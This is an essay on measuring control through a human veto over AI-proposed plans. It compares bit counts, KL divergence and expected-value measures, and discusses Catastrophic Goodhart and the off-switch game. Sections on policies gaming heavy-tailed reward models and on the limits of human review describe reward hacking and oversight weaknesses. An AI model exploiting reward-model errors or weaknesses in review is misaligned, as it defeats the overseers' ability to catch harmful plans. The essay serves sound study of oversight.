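# Veto power, catastrophic outcomes and the limits of counting bits of selection

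## Choosing among proposals, vetoes and bits of selection

A veto is the power to stop a proposal without the power to choose its replacement. Editors have it over manuscripts, ministers over their departments' plans, and people increasingly over the plans of machines. In each case, a proposer (a machine, a subordinate or a committee) searches through possible courses of action and proposes one, which someone else then accepts or rejects.

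How much control the second party has over the result depends on how one measures control. One measure, from information theory, counts in bits how far each party narrowed the possibilities. By that measure, the searcher has nearly all the control, and a person who only rejects the occasional bad proposal has almost none. But the measure doesn't account for which outcomes the person excluded, and a single rejection may have prevented a catastrophe.

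### The proposer and the selector

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, has long separated searching from selecting. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, argued that solving a problem is largely selecting the right element from a set, and that a person with a modest power of selection could build machines that select far more than the person could alone. Krippendorff, in *Intelligence Amplification*, a dictionary entry on Ashby's idea, describes the usual design. One system generates possible courses of action, another picks out the suitable ones by an external criterion, and the two go back and forth until something meets the criterion. The arrangement is attractive because the designer need not know the full range of alternatives, but this also causes most of the trouble with it, since the person making the final choice may be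 judging plans they could not have produced.

A selector that can choose among several proposals has some say over what happens, while one that can only accept or reject a single proposal has only a veto. Rejection leads to the default outcome, which can be anything from no change to a second proposal from the same source.

A veto can take the form of required approval, where nothing happens until a person says yes, or a stop-only veto, where the action goes ahead unless a person says no in time. If the person is asleep, distracted or overwhelmed, required approval blocks the action and a stop-only veto lets it through. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, places both on a scale of five levels. At the first level, a human deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second,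 a program lists targets and a human chooses among them. At the third, which is required approval, the program selects the target and a human must approve it. At the fourth, the human has a stop-only veto and restricted time to use it. At the fifth, the program attacks without human involvement.

Both forms are in everyday use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user by default to approve each action. Users can turn this off and still interrupt the program as it runs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people move from the first form to the second as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had all actions approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. The most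 common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

### What a bit counts

A bit is the amount of choice in one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If a coin is hidden under one of eight cups, asking whether it is under the left four cuts the possibilities to four. A second such question leaves two and a third leaves one, so finding the coin takes three bits. In general, picking one of k equally likely options takes log₂ k bits, where log₂ k is the number of times you double 1 to reach k. Picking one of 1,024 options takes 10 bits, and picking one of three takes about 1.58, which is not a whole number because three is not a power of two.

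The scale turns enormous searches into small numbers. Ashby imagined searching for one particular atom in the visible universe, which he estimated to contain about 10⁷³ atoms. Testing a million atoms a second would take so many centuries that the number would not fit across his page. Halving the remaining atoms once a second, if anyone could do it, would take just over four minutes, because 10⁷³ is about 2²⁴².

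Bits of selection also add up. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits, so a 2-bit selection followed by a 3-bit selection leaves another 0.7 bits for someone to supply, if only by tossing coins. Two parties can therefore split a decision, and it makes no difference who supplies which part. In Ashby's example, a husband decides that the new car must cost less than £1,000 and leaves the rest of the choice to his wife.

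A proposer contributes far more bits of selection than the person who chooses among the proposals. In one of Ashby's exercises, a penny stamp is treated as a pattern of 15,000 dots, each at one of ten intensities, which takes about 49,800 bits to specify. The Queen, choosing among three finished designs, contributes 1.6 bits. Ashby asked readers to explain why the figures differ. His own text explains that the quantity of selection depends on the set of possibilities, not on the object selected, and the two calculations start from different sets.

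*Endless Forms Most Similar* (Kreminski, 2025) applies the same kind of reasoning to art that people make with AI tools. A 1,500-word text reflects roughly 1,500 or more decisions. When a tool generates the whole text from a one-sentence instruction, it makes most of those decisions, and the result reflects little of the person's intent. Generating four versions and keeping the best would add two bits of selection.

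### Rankings and shifted probabilities

Few real choices come as a list of equally likely options. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a count that needs only an order of preference among outcomes and a measure of how common each outcome would be if nobody were steering. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) he took the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and then the negative logarithm of that share:

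optimisation power = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

An outcome in the top quarter scores 2 bits, and one that only one in a million outcomes can match scores 19.9. Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, reserves the term "optimization power" for optimisation per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics, whereas Yudkowsky's figure is a total.

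The third count, the Kullback–Leibler divergence or KL divergence, does without preferences altogether. It measures how far a choice shifts the probabilities of outcomes away from what they were without it. Write Q(x) for the probability of outcome x by default and P(x) for its probability given the choice. Then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over all outcomes. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) If two outcomes are equally likely by default and someone makes one of them certain, the divergence is 1 bit. If the person only raises its probability to 90%, the divergence is 0.53 bits. With no shift at all it is zero.

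For a person who picks the best of 1,024 equally likely options, all three counts give 10 bits. If the person picks the worst option instead, the KL divergence is still 10 bits, because the choice moves the probabilities just as far, but the optimisation power is zero, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), an essay on the mathematics of such counts, therefore treats KL divergence as a goal-neutral measure of "disturbance". When developers train a language model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, they limit its KL divergence from the more familiar model they started with. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes this as giving up some of the gains from training in a reasonable attempt to avoid catastrophic behaviour.

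People like these counts mainly because none of them needs a scale of value. Putting numbers on outcomes is contentious, and the numbers that decision theory supplies have no natural zero or unit, so doubling them all or adding a hundred to each leaves the preferences they describe unchanged. Such changes don't affect a count in bits. A count in bits also carries over across domains. Ashby applied his to genes that shape a heart, a manager laying out a factory and a mathematician programming a computer. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems, and offered his measure as a standard to reason by.

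### The objection

In a simple example, a proposer puts forward plans one at a time, and a person accepts or rejects each one. If the person rejects a plan, nothing happens, so the default outcome is worth 0. One plan in 1,000 is ruinous and loses 1,000,000 units of value. Each of the other 999 gains between 0 and 1 unit, with the gains spread evenly over that range.

1. Bit counts depend on the probabilities or the ranking of outcomes, and not on how large the gains and losses are.
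2. Control over what happens depends on how large the gains and losses are.
3. Some harms are vastly larger than ordinary gains.
4. A person can recognise the proposals that would cause such harms, and stop them.
5. Therefore a rare rejection can amount to more control than a great deal of search.

Premise 1 is true almost by definition. If the loss in the example were 10 units instead of 1,000,000, the probabilities and the ranking of plans would not change, so all three counts would stay the same. If the chance of a ruinous plan rose from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 while the others shrank in proportion, the KL divergence would be about 0.0006 bits, just as it would be if that plan were harmless. Yudkowsky's own illustration is a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Setting it correctly is one bit of work for someone who does not know its position. In Ashby's book,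 too, the choice between two machines is 1 bit whatever the machines contain.

*Optimisation Measures* lists the properties needed in a measure that takes magnitudes into account. It should stay the same when the values are rescaled or their zero point is shifted, vary continuously, rise whenever the expected value rises, be zero when the expected value doesn't change, and be an average over the individual outcomes. The essay proves that any measure with all these properties is just expected value with some choice of zero and unit. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the averaging and counting the smallest KL divergence that would have achieved a result at least as good. This gives a count in bits, but it uses magnitudes only to decide which results are at least as good as others. Screening out the ruinous plans in the example would still score no more than about 0.0014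 bits.

A defender of bit counts has more room to respond at premise 2. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a short post on the discussion site LessWrong, criticised Yudkowsky's measure for recording how hard a solution is to find and not how good it is. A solution ten thousand bits harder to find might be only slightly better. One reply was that this is a merit, because if a great deal of extra search buys very little, the problem has little room for improvement, and a measure of search should keep that fact separate from the effort. This seems right as a defence of the bit as a measure of search, but it leaves open whether anyone should read the same number as a person's share of control.

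Ashby used an analogy for another purpose that is also relevant here. A crane driver spends all his effort moving switch gear, while coal supplies the energy that lifts the load. An engineer who adds up the energy will correctly find that the driver contributes almost none of it. Yet the driver decides whether the locomotive goes up or stays on the quay, so the energy total is no guide to who controls the crane.

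The other two premises are empirical, and the example assumes the first, that rare, extreme harms dominate the expected loss. Even if each of the 999 harmless plans gained a full unit, their combined gain would offset less than a thousandth of the one loss. Evidence is needed to establish whether real harms follow this pattern and how often actions that could cause extreme harm occur. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions AI agents took through its API were irreversible, but its example was sending an email to a customer, which is seldom a disaster.

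The argument depends most on premise 4, which has the least support from arithmetic. It assumes that the person with the veto can tell the ruinous plan from the 999 others, will do so in time, and can enforce the rejection. If any of these assumptions is false, the large loss in the example is a reason not to rely on the veto. The following sections test the premises, starting with the number of bits in a single rejection.

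## The number of bits in a single rejection

In the example, one plan in 1,000 loses 1,000,000 units. A person who stops every such plan removes 1,000 units of expected loss from each plan that comes up. The number of bits of selection the person supplies depends on what one counts. Four ways of counting are defensible, and they give results from 0.0014 bits to nearly 10.

### Four counts for one veto

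KL divergence gives the smallest figure. Suppose a choice rules out outcomes with a total probability of e and leaves the others in their old proportions. Every remaining probability then grows by the same factor, 1/(1 − e), and the sum in the definition collapses to

D(P‖Q) = −log₂(1 − e)

If each plan has a probability e = 0.001 of being ruinous, a veto that rejects every ruinous plan provides −log₂(1 − e) ≈ 0.0014 bits of selection per plan. The figure is small because an unreviewed plan would usually have been safe anyway. Even in a run of 1,000 unreviewed plans, there is a 36.8% chance that none is ruinous. A veto over the whole run raises that chance to 100%, which amounts to 1.44 bits, or 0.0014 per plan.

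The formula assumes that the proposer replaces each rejected plan with another from the same mix. In the example, nothing happens instead, so the veto makes that outcome more likely. If the chance of nothing happening was one in a million before the veto, the divergence rises to about 0.01 bits. If outcomes are sorted only into ruin and no ruin, the divergence is 0.0014 bits whether or not rejected plans are replaced.

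A second way to count the bits is by the capacity of the verdict, which is at most 1 bit for a yes or no. This capacity depends on which verdicts the reviewer can give, so it stays the same even if the reviewer never rejects anything.

The other two counts are based on surprise, which is the base-2 logarithm of one over an event's probability. An acceptance, with a probability of 999 in 1,000, has a surprise of 0.0014 bits. A rejection, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, has a surprise of 9.97 bits. The average of the two, weighted by how often each occurs, is the entropy of the verdict, 0.0114 bits per decision. The most compact record of a long series of verdicts would need about that many bits per verdict.

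A defender of bit counts may well choose 9.97 bits, because the objection is about a single rejection and averaging in the 999 acceptances only dilutes the figure. Counted this way, rejecting one plan in 1,000 is about as much selection as picking one option from 1,000, so a veto no longer amounts to almost no bits.

Measuring the surprise of a single rejection is a good answer to the complaint that bits make vetoes look small. It gives weaker support to the idea that bits measure control, because surprise depends only on rarity. A reviewer who randomly rejects one harmless plan in 1,000 also scores 9.97 bits per rejection. When ruinous plans become more common, each rejection scores fewer bits, even though the veto is more valuable.

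| | 1 plan in 1,000 loses 1,000,000 | 1 plan in 1,000 loses 10 | 1 plan in 10 loses 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (bits) | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.152 |
| Capacity (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy per decision (bits) | 0.0114 | 0.0114 | 0.469 |
| Surprise of a rejection (bits) | 9.97 | 9.97 | 3.32 |
| Expected loss removed per plan (units) | 1,000 | 0.01 | 100,000 |

Premise 1 therefore survives whichever of the four counts one prefers.

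### A long search through ordinary plans

We can compare the veto with a search for good plans. Someone draws 1,024 of the harmless plans, whose gains are spread evenly between 0 and 1 unit, and keeps the one with the largest gain. Measured as log₂ k, where k is the number of plans drawn, this is 10 bits of selection.

The KL divergence is lower, at 8.56 bits. With a fixed list of 1,024 options the two counts agree, because the best option is always the same one. Here the plans come fresh from a continuous range, so the best of them lands near the top but not always in the same place. For n draws without ties, the divergence is

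D = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats

and the shortfall against log₂ n approaches 1.44 bits as n grows. The formula is a limiting case of one that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive for a wider family of divergences.

The search gains little from those bits. A random plan gains 0.5 units on average and the best of 1,024 gains 0.999, an improvement of just under 0.5. Drawing about a million plans would raise the count to 20 bits but still improve on a random plan by less than 0.5. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) describes a similar limit for language models that write n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Under suitable conditions, the chosen answer beats a single ordinary answer about n/(n + 1) of the time. That win rate can exceed an even chance by at most one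 half, while the KL divergence has no upper limit.

The veto removes 1,000 units of expected loss using 0.0014 bits of selection, while the search adds half a unit using 8.56 bits. The veto's benefit per bit is nearly 12 million times as large.

This comparison somewhat understates the value of search because it confines the searcher to harmless plans. Suppose the searcher instead draws from the full mix and ranks plans by their true value. Picking the better of two plans is 1 bit by log₂ k, and it ends in ruin only if both plans are ruinous, which happens one time in a million. Expected loss falls from 1,000 units to 1, so a searcher who can recognise ruin gets most of the benefit of a veto with a single bit of selection. A searcher who ranks plans by a score that misses the ruin gains the half unit but leaves the expected loss unchanged. The veto's large advantage per bit therefore comes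 from the ability to recognise a ruinous plan, which the bit count presupposes.

### When bits limit consequences

Bits are not irrelevant to consequences. A small KL divergence does limit how far an expected loss can fall, provided one also knows something about the size of the losses. The limit follows from an inequality named after the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. Write Q for the probabilities without the veto, P for the probabilities with it, and E for an expected value. With D in nats, every function f of the outcome satisfies

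E_P[f] ≤ D(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[e^f]

as long as D and the last expected value are finite. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) sets out these conditions, and notes that the two sides meet when f is the logarithm of P/Q.

Let L be the loss from a plan, which is zero or more, and let λ be any positive number.

1. Setting f = −λL in the inequality gives −λE_P[L] ≤ D + ln E_Q[e^(−λL)].
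2. For any x of zero or more, e^(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2. The last term in step 1 is therefore at most −λE_Q[L] + λ²E_Q[L²]/2.
3. Rearranging gives E_Q[L] − E_P[L] ≤ D/λ + λE_Q[L²]/2.
4. The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2D / E_Q[L²]).

Hence

expected loss saved ≤ √(2 × D × E_Q[L²])

*PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2020) uses a lemma of the same form to bound how much a learning algorithm's expected loss can change when one training example changes.

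In the example, D is 0.0010005 nats. The average squared loss, E_Q[L²], is 0.001 × 1,000,000², or 10⁹. The bound is about 1,415 units, and the veto saves 1,000. If the ruinous plan lost only 10 units, D would be the same, but the bound would fall to 0.014 and the saving to 0.01. The size of the loss affects the bound only through E_Q[L²], which a count in bits leaves out.

The saving is about 71% of the bound, as it would be for any rare loss of a fixed size. A veto aimed at such a loss therefore achieves close to the most possible with so small a shift in probabilities.

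Bits are a better guide to a reviewer's effect when losses have a known and modest cap. If no plan could lose more than 1 unit, a shift of 0.0014 bits could save at most 0.045 units. An editor choosing between competent manuscripts may be in roughly this position, where a low bit count does imply a small effect.

The bound uses the average squared loss instead of the more familiar variance. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) points out that the average squared loss can be much larger, because it equals the variance plus the square of the mean. For a rare disaster, though, the two are nearly equal. In the example, the square of the mean is 10⁶ and the average squared loss is 10⁹, so the variance is only 0.1% smaller.

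If a harm is so heavy-tailed that its average squared loss is infinite, the bound places no limit on the saving. Replacing x²/2 in step 2 with xᵖ/p, for some p between 1 and 2, gives a version that needs only the average of Lᵖ to be finite. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (Eshima, Esposito and Paudice, 2026) uses the same kind of condition to study how far a quantity computed from independent observations can stray from its expected value. For losses of zero or more, the probability that a sample average falls well below the true average shrinks exponentially with the size of the gap, even when the variance is infinite. There is no such guarantee for sample averages that are too high, because a single extreme loss can produce one.

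### The same few bits in the other direction

Because losses can't be negative, a veto also can't save more than the original expected loss, which is 1,000 units in the example. That limit doesn't apply to selection that makes ruin more likely. The same 0.0014 bits could raise the chance of ruin from 1 in 1,000 to about 2.7 in 1,000, adding about 1,700 units of expected loss. This increase is finite only because a single loss is capped at 1,000,000 units.

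*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves what happens without a cap. It concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to score highly on a reward model, a second program that predicts human approval. Developers usually penalize KL divergence from the starting model, mainly to contain errors in those predictions. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim at it.

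The central theorem applies to any distribution Q that has a finite mean and is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. For every target M and every positive limit on KL divergence, however small, there is a distribution P within the limit whose mean exceeds M.

The proof constructs P by choosing a high threshold t and raising the probability of exceeding it to c/t, keeping everything else in proportion. This raises the mean by at least about c, since a draw from P exceeds t with probability c/t. The divergence is roughly (c/t) × ln(1/q), where q is the original probability of exceeding t. Under heavy tails ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises, while the mean still increases by at least about c.

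For example, suppose the original probability of exceeding x is 1/x³ for x above 1, and c is 100. The mean rises by about 150 whether t is a million or a billion, but the KL divergence is 0.0045 bits in the first case and 0.0000065 bits in the second. This can't happen with a light tail. If the probability of exceeding x were e^(−x), raising the mean by 1 in this way would take a KL divergence of close to 1 nat, however high the threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that under light tails, a limit on KL divergence also limits the mean, and the gain in the mean approaches zero as the divergence does.

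The paper relates scores to real value by treating the score as true value plus error. If true value has a light tail and the errors make the score heavy-tailed, some policies (rules for choosing outputs) get arbitrarily high scores while their KL divergence from the original model approaches zero. Their true value approaches a level no higher than the original model's. This part of the argument does not require error and value to be independent.

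A more hopeful theorem requires that error and true value be independent and both light-tailed, that true value have no upper limit, and that the score have a continuous distribution. Under these conditions, relaxing the KL penalty makes the true value of the best-scoring policy rise without limit. Whether staying close to the original model offers any protection depends on how heavy the tail is.

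It is less clear whether real reward models have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two, scoring 30,000 random strings and 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random strings. The researchers also searched for strings that one reward model wrongly rated highly. A language model that produced the best of these 1% of the time would move by 13.35 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03, a small gain for such a large change. The theorem also proves only that the bad policies exist, and training may not find them.

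### Replies and extensions

Earlier experiments had nonetheless found that true quality fell as models were optimised for a score. Kwa and colleagues suspected that error and value were not independent in those cases. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, work out two cases without the independence assumption. When value and error are both normally distributed and value varies more, selecting for higher scores keeps raising value, even as the correlation between score and value fades. In the other case, value is light-tailed, error is heavy-tailed, and large errors tend to accompany low value, so selecting for high scores drives value to its minimum. For one setting of their formula, each doubling of the required score cuts the expected value to a quarter. Even with heavy-tailed error, optimisation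 generally remains useful if value has a heavier tail, according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025).

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalise large increases in probability more severely. For an order α above 1 it is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) × log₂ Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α)

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL divergence as α approaches 1, and for very large α it depends only on the outcome whose probability has grown by the largest factor. In the numerical example above, raising the threshold from a million to a billion cut the KL divergence almost to zero. It raises the Rényi divergence of order 2 from about 33 bits to 43, because outcomes beyond the higher threshold become 10²⁰ times more likely than originally, compared with 10¹⁴ times at the lower threshold.

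Zhang and colleagues prove their guarantee for tails that fall like e^(−x^θ), including those with θ below 1, which are heavier than exponential but lighter than the power law in the example. Within that class, a cap on Rényi divergence keeps the possible gain in score finite. Choosing the best of n answers also keeps the gain finite, because it can make no answer more than n times as likely. In their experiments with deliberately heavy-tailed rewards, the new penalty restrained extreme scores better than KL divergence did.

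A veto that leaves the remaining outcomes in proportion has a Rényi divergence of 0.0014 bits at every order, because it makes none of them more than about 1.001 times as likely. Adding weight to a remote tail produces an equally small KL divergence but a very large Rényi divergence at higher orders. Higher-order Rényi divergence is therefore better than KL divergence for detecting a proposer's drift towards rare disasters. It still doesn't measure the value of a veto, because it doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

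Another remedy is to cap the score, which rules out heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can backfire where true stakes are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading, because capped rewards give a program no incentive to pursue the largest gains or avoid the largest losses. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) find that catastrophe is possible even when the true reward always lies between −1 and 1. In their model, a designer writes down an objective in advance and a highly capable program pursues it. Assuming that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, they prove a minimum amount of information about the designer's wishes that a safe objective must contain. This minimum grows with the difficulty of describing a safe outcome and with the number of alternatives needed in case the first choices are unattainable.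 For a program that maintains a power grid's software, they suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues add that a designer can usually rule out any particular failure once someone has identified it, but that it is hard to list all the failures beforehand. A reviewer with a veto does not need the list, because they are judging a specific plan and can stop it with one bit if they can foresee its consequences.

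## Control measured by the difference a choice makes

Premise 2 of the objection is that control over what happens depends on how large the gains and losses are. A defender of bit counts can deny that gains and losses belong in a measure of control. To test the premise, we need to build a measure that includes them and check whether it gives sensible answers in awkward cases.

The simplest such measure is the outcome difference, which is the expected value of what happens with a person's choice minus the expected value of what would have happened without it. With V for the value of an outcome, P for the probabilities given the choice and Q for the probabilities without it,

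outcome difference = E_P[V] − E_Q[V]

KL divergence and the outcome difference compare the same two sets of probabilities. The outcome difference also depends on how good or bad each outcome is, so it is negative when the choice makes matters worse.

### The value of information

The decision theorist Ronald Howard argued for a measure of this kind in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Claude Shannon's theory of communication assigns the same amount of information to any two equally probable events, even if, in Howard's example, one is losing everything on the stock market and the other is having whale steak for supper. Howard argued that probabilities alone, without consequences, could not show how much an uncertainty matters to someone making a decision.

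Howard defined the value of a piece of information as the expected value of the best decision made with it, minus that of the best decision made without it. In his example, a builder bids for a contract without knowing the cost of the work, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, or the lowest rival bid, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. The builder's best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning the rival bid beforehand would add 27/96, while learning the cost would add only 1/96. Knowing the rival bid is therefore worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, although its range is only twice as wide and specifying it to the same precision takes just one more bit.

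By this definition, information has value only if it could change a decision. A reviewer's verdict is information about a plan, and the veto lets that information change what happens.

Much the same proposal came up in the debate on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 essay that preceded *Optimisation Measures*. One commenter suggested dropping bits and measuring the gain in utility over what would have happened anyway. Without that baseline, the commenter noted, someone could rank "the laws of physics continue unbroken" above a vast list of ways of breaking them, and score an enormous amount of optimisation by doing nothing.

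The commenter also offered two ways of making the result independent of the units of value. The first, dividing the improvement by the standard deviation of outcomes under the baseline, works poorly for rare disasters. In the example of the thousand plans, the veto saves 1,000 units but scores only 0.032, because the disaster that makes the veto valuable also raises the standard deviation, to about 31,600. If the ruinous plan lost 10 units instead of 1,000,000, the veto would score 0.023, so this scaling loses nearly all the sensitivity to stakes that was the reason for abandoning bits. The second, dividing by the largest improvement possible, works better, giving 0.9995 for the large loss and 0.02 for the small one, but it requires an upper limit on how good outcomes can be.

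### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small model, with one robot and one human, to calculate the value of a veto. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. It aims to do what is best for the human but is uncertain about U, which the human knows. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to permit it or switch the robot off.

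A rational human permits the action if U is at least zero and stops it otherwise, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Without the human's verdict, the robot has to choose between acting and switching off on the strength of the average alone. The veto therefore adds

value of the veto = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This can't be negative, just as free information can't harm someone who uses it well. It is zero if the robot already knows U, because the human then has nothing to add.

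Suppose U follows a bell curve centred on zero. The human stops half of all actions, so each verdict carries exactly 1 bit, however wide the curve is. The veto is worth about 0.4 standard deviations of U, and doubling all the stakes doubles its worth. Premise 2 looks right in this case.

In the example of the thousand plans, one plan in 1,000 loses 1,000,000 units and the rest gain half a unit on average, so E[U] is about −999.5. A perfect veto raises the expected value to 0.4995. The formula compares this figure with 0 rather than −999.5, because a robot that knew the odds and had no one to consult would switch itself off. By this measure, the veto is worth 0.4995 units per plan.

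The same veto is worth 1,000 units compared with a system that runs every plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the value in their game is always the smaller of these two figures: the gain the veto preserves compared with switching off, and the loss it prevents compared with going ahead.

This is a serious problem for the objection. Compared with switching the system off, the veto gains about half a unit, no more than the long search through 1,024 harmless plans. Raising the loss from a million units to a billion would not change this, because people who would otherwise switch the system off never face the loss. A rare rejection matters more than a long search only if the dangerous system would otherwise run.

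### Choosing the baseline

The baseline should be whatever would happen without the veto, and that varies. A company in a hurry might run the system unreviewed, whereas a regulator might forbid it. People who knew the odds in the example and had no reviewer would run the system only if fewer than about one plan in two million were ruinous. Someone who values the veto at 1,000 units is assuming that the people in charge would otherwise act recklessly or that they don't know the odds. Both happen, but anyone who uses that figure should state the assumption.

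One participant in the debate on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that choosing the default is nearly the whole problem. In this participant's view, the world goes only one way and the alternatives exist only in someone's mind, so a measure that depends on them describes the observer's beliefs rather than the world. Another participant replied that an experiment could replace the imagined alternative. To measure a room-tidying robot, one could record what happens in a messy room with the robot, then set up the same room again and record what happens without it. Such experiments are seldom possible with catastrophes, where estimates of a veto's worth have to rest on arguments about what people would have done.

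Bit counts have the same problem. In the tidying example, the room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it. If a flatmate would have tidied the room half the time, the robot scores only 1 bit for the same work.

### Coin tosses and blanket refusals

A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin will sometimes reject a ruinous plan. That rejection saves 1,000,000 units, as much as a careful reviewer's would have. The two reviewers differ in what they would have done with a different plan, which a single decision doesn't show.

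A short calculation separates the two. Let A be 1 when the reviewer accepts a plan and 0 when the reviewer rejects it, and let r be the share of plans rejected. Compared with running every plan, the outcome difference is

E[A × U] − E[U] = Cov(A, U) − r × E[U]

The covariance, Cov(A, U), is positive if the reviewer tends to accept the better plans, and zero if the verdicts are unrelated to the plans' value. The remaining term is the effect of rejecting the same number of plans at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar split for a U with a bell-shaped distribution. One term depends on how steeply the human's decision varies with U, and the other is the expected loss if the off switch were triggered at random.

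The table applies this to five reviewers, with all figures in units per plan.

| Reviewer | Compared with running every plan | Compared with switching off | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects exactly the ruinous plans | 1,000 | 0.4995 | 999.0 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 499.8 | −499.8 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 999.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | −999.5 | 0 |
| Accepts only the ruinous plans | −0.4995 | −1,000 | −999.0 |

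Compared with running every plan, a reviewer who rejects everything without reading it does 99.95% as well as a perfect one. The figure is right about the consequences, since refusing to run such a system prevents nearly all the harm, but it is a poor measure of the reviewer, because anything that blocked every plan would do as well. Comparing the veto with switching the system off gives this reviewer no credit, and neither does the covariance.

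The veto beats switching the system off only if the miss rate, the share of ruinous plans that the reviewer lets through, is below about 1 in 2,000. A reviewer who catches half of the ruinous plans and rejects nothing else saves 500 units per plan compared with running the system without a veto, but switching it off would be better by another 499.5 units per plan.

How likely people are to be that good depends on how their mistakes vary with the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a fallible human who permits an action with probability

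1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less rational human. Such a person often errs when little is at stake and almost never when a great deal is. With β equal to 1 unit, this reviewer would accept only about 62% of the harmless plans in the example, but would practically never accept a ruinous one, and the veto would still be worth about 0.33 units compared with switching off.

The assumption favours vetoes, since the largest harms may not be the easiest to recognise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might hold, and shows that the robot's best choice then depends on just five statistics.

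### Power and luck

Political scientists faced a similar problem when they tried to measure power, because people often get what they want without having caused it. The political theorist Brian Barry distinguished power from luck in his 1980 article "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?". *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out his definitions. Luck is how likely you are to get what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying improves those odds. Power depends on how much opposition you could overcome. Lukes and Haglund explain that if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier but no more powerful.

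Barry's terms fit a veto well. Someone who hopes to get through 1,000 plans without a disaster has a 36.8% chance of doing so with no review, and this chance is luck in Barry's sense. A perfect veto adds the other 63.2 percentage points, which are decisiveness.

*Strategic Power Revisited* (Napel and Widgrén, 2002) gives examples of success without power. Luxembourg originally had too few votes in the European Economic Community ever to decide an outcome, but its views were so close to those of Belgium and the Netherlands that it did well anyway. In another, a group of boys votes on how to spend the afternoon, and the leader's little brother comes along without a vote. Since his tastes resemble the leader's, he enjoys the chosen activity more, on average, than the boys who voted for it.

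An earlier index of power measured how close outcomes came to each player's wishes, so it would have ranked Luxembourg and the little brother as powerful. Napel and Widgrén show the flaw with three voters who choose between −1, 0 and 1 by majority, where 0 wins unless two of them agree on something else. One voter always wants 0, and the other two are equally likely to want any of the three options. On average, the result is 2/9 away from what the first voter wants and 4/9 away from what each of the others wants. Taking away the first voter's vote changes none of these figures, so the index ranks highest a voter whose vote makes no difference.

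In simple voting models where everyone is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the rest, a voter with no power still succeeds half the time. The share of decisions that go a voter's way is ½ + ½β, where β, the voter's power, is now the probability that their vote is decisive.

*Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (Napel and Widgrén, 2004) defines power as the sensitivity of the outcome to a player. It compares the actual outcome with a "shadow outcome" that the player could have brought about. In their 2002 paper, Napel and Widgrén ask whether a change in what the player wants would change the outcome, and whether the two changes would match. When three people vote on a position along a line, for instance, the median voter has full power over small changes, because the outcome moves exactly as far as that voter's preference does, while the other two have none. There are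 usually several possible shadow outcomes, so analysts again have to choose a baseline.

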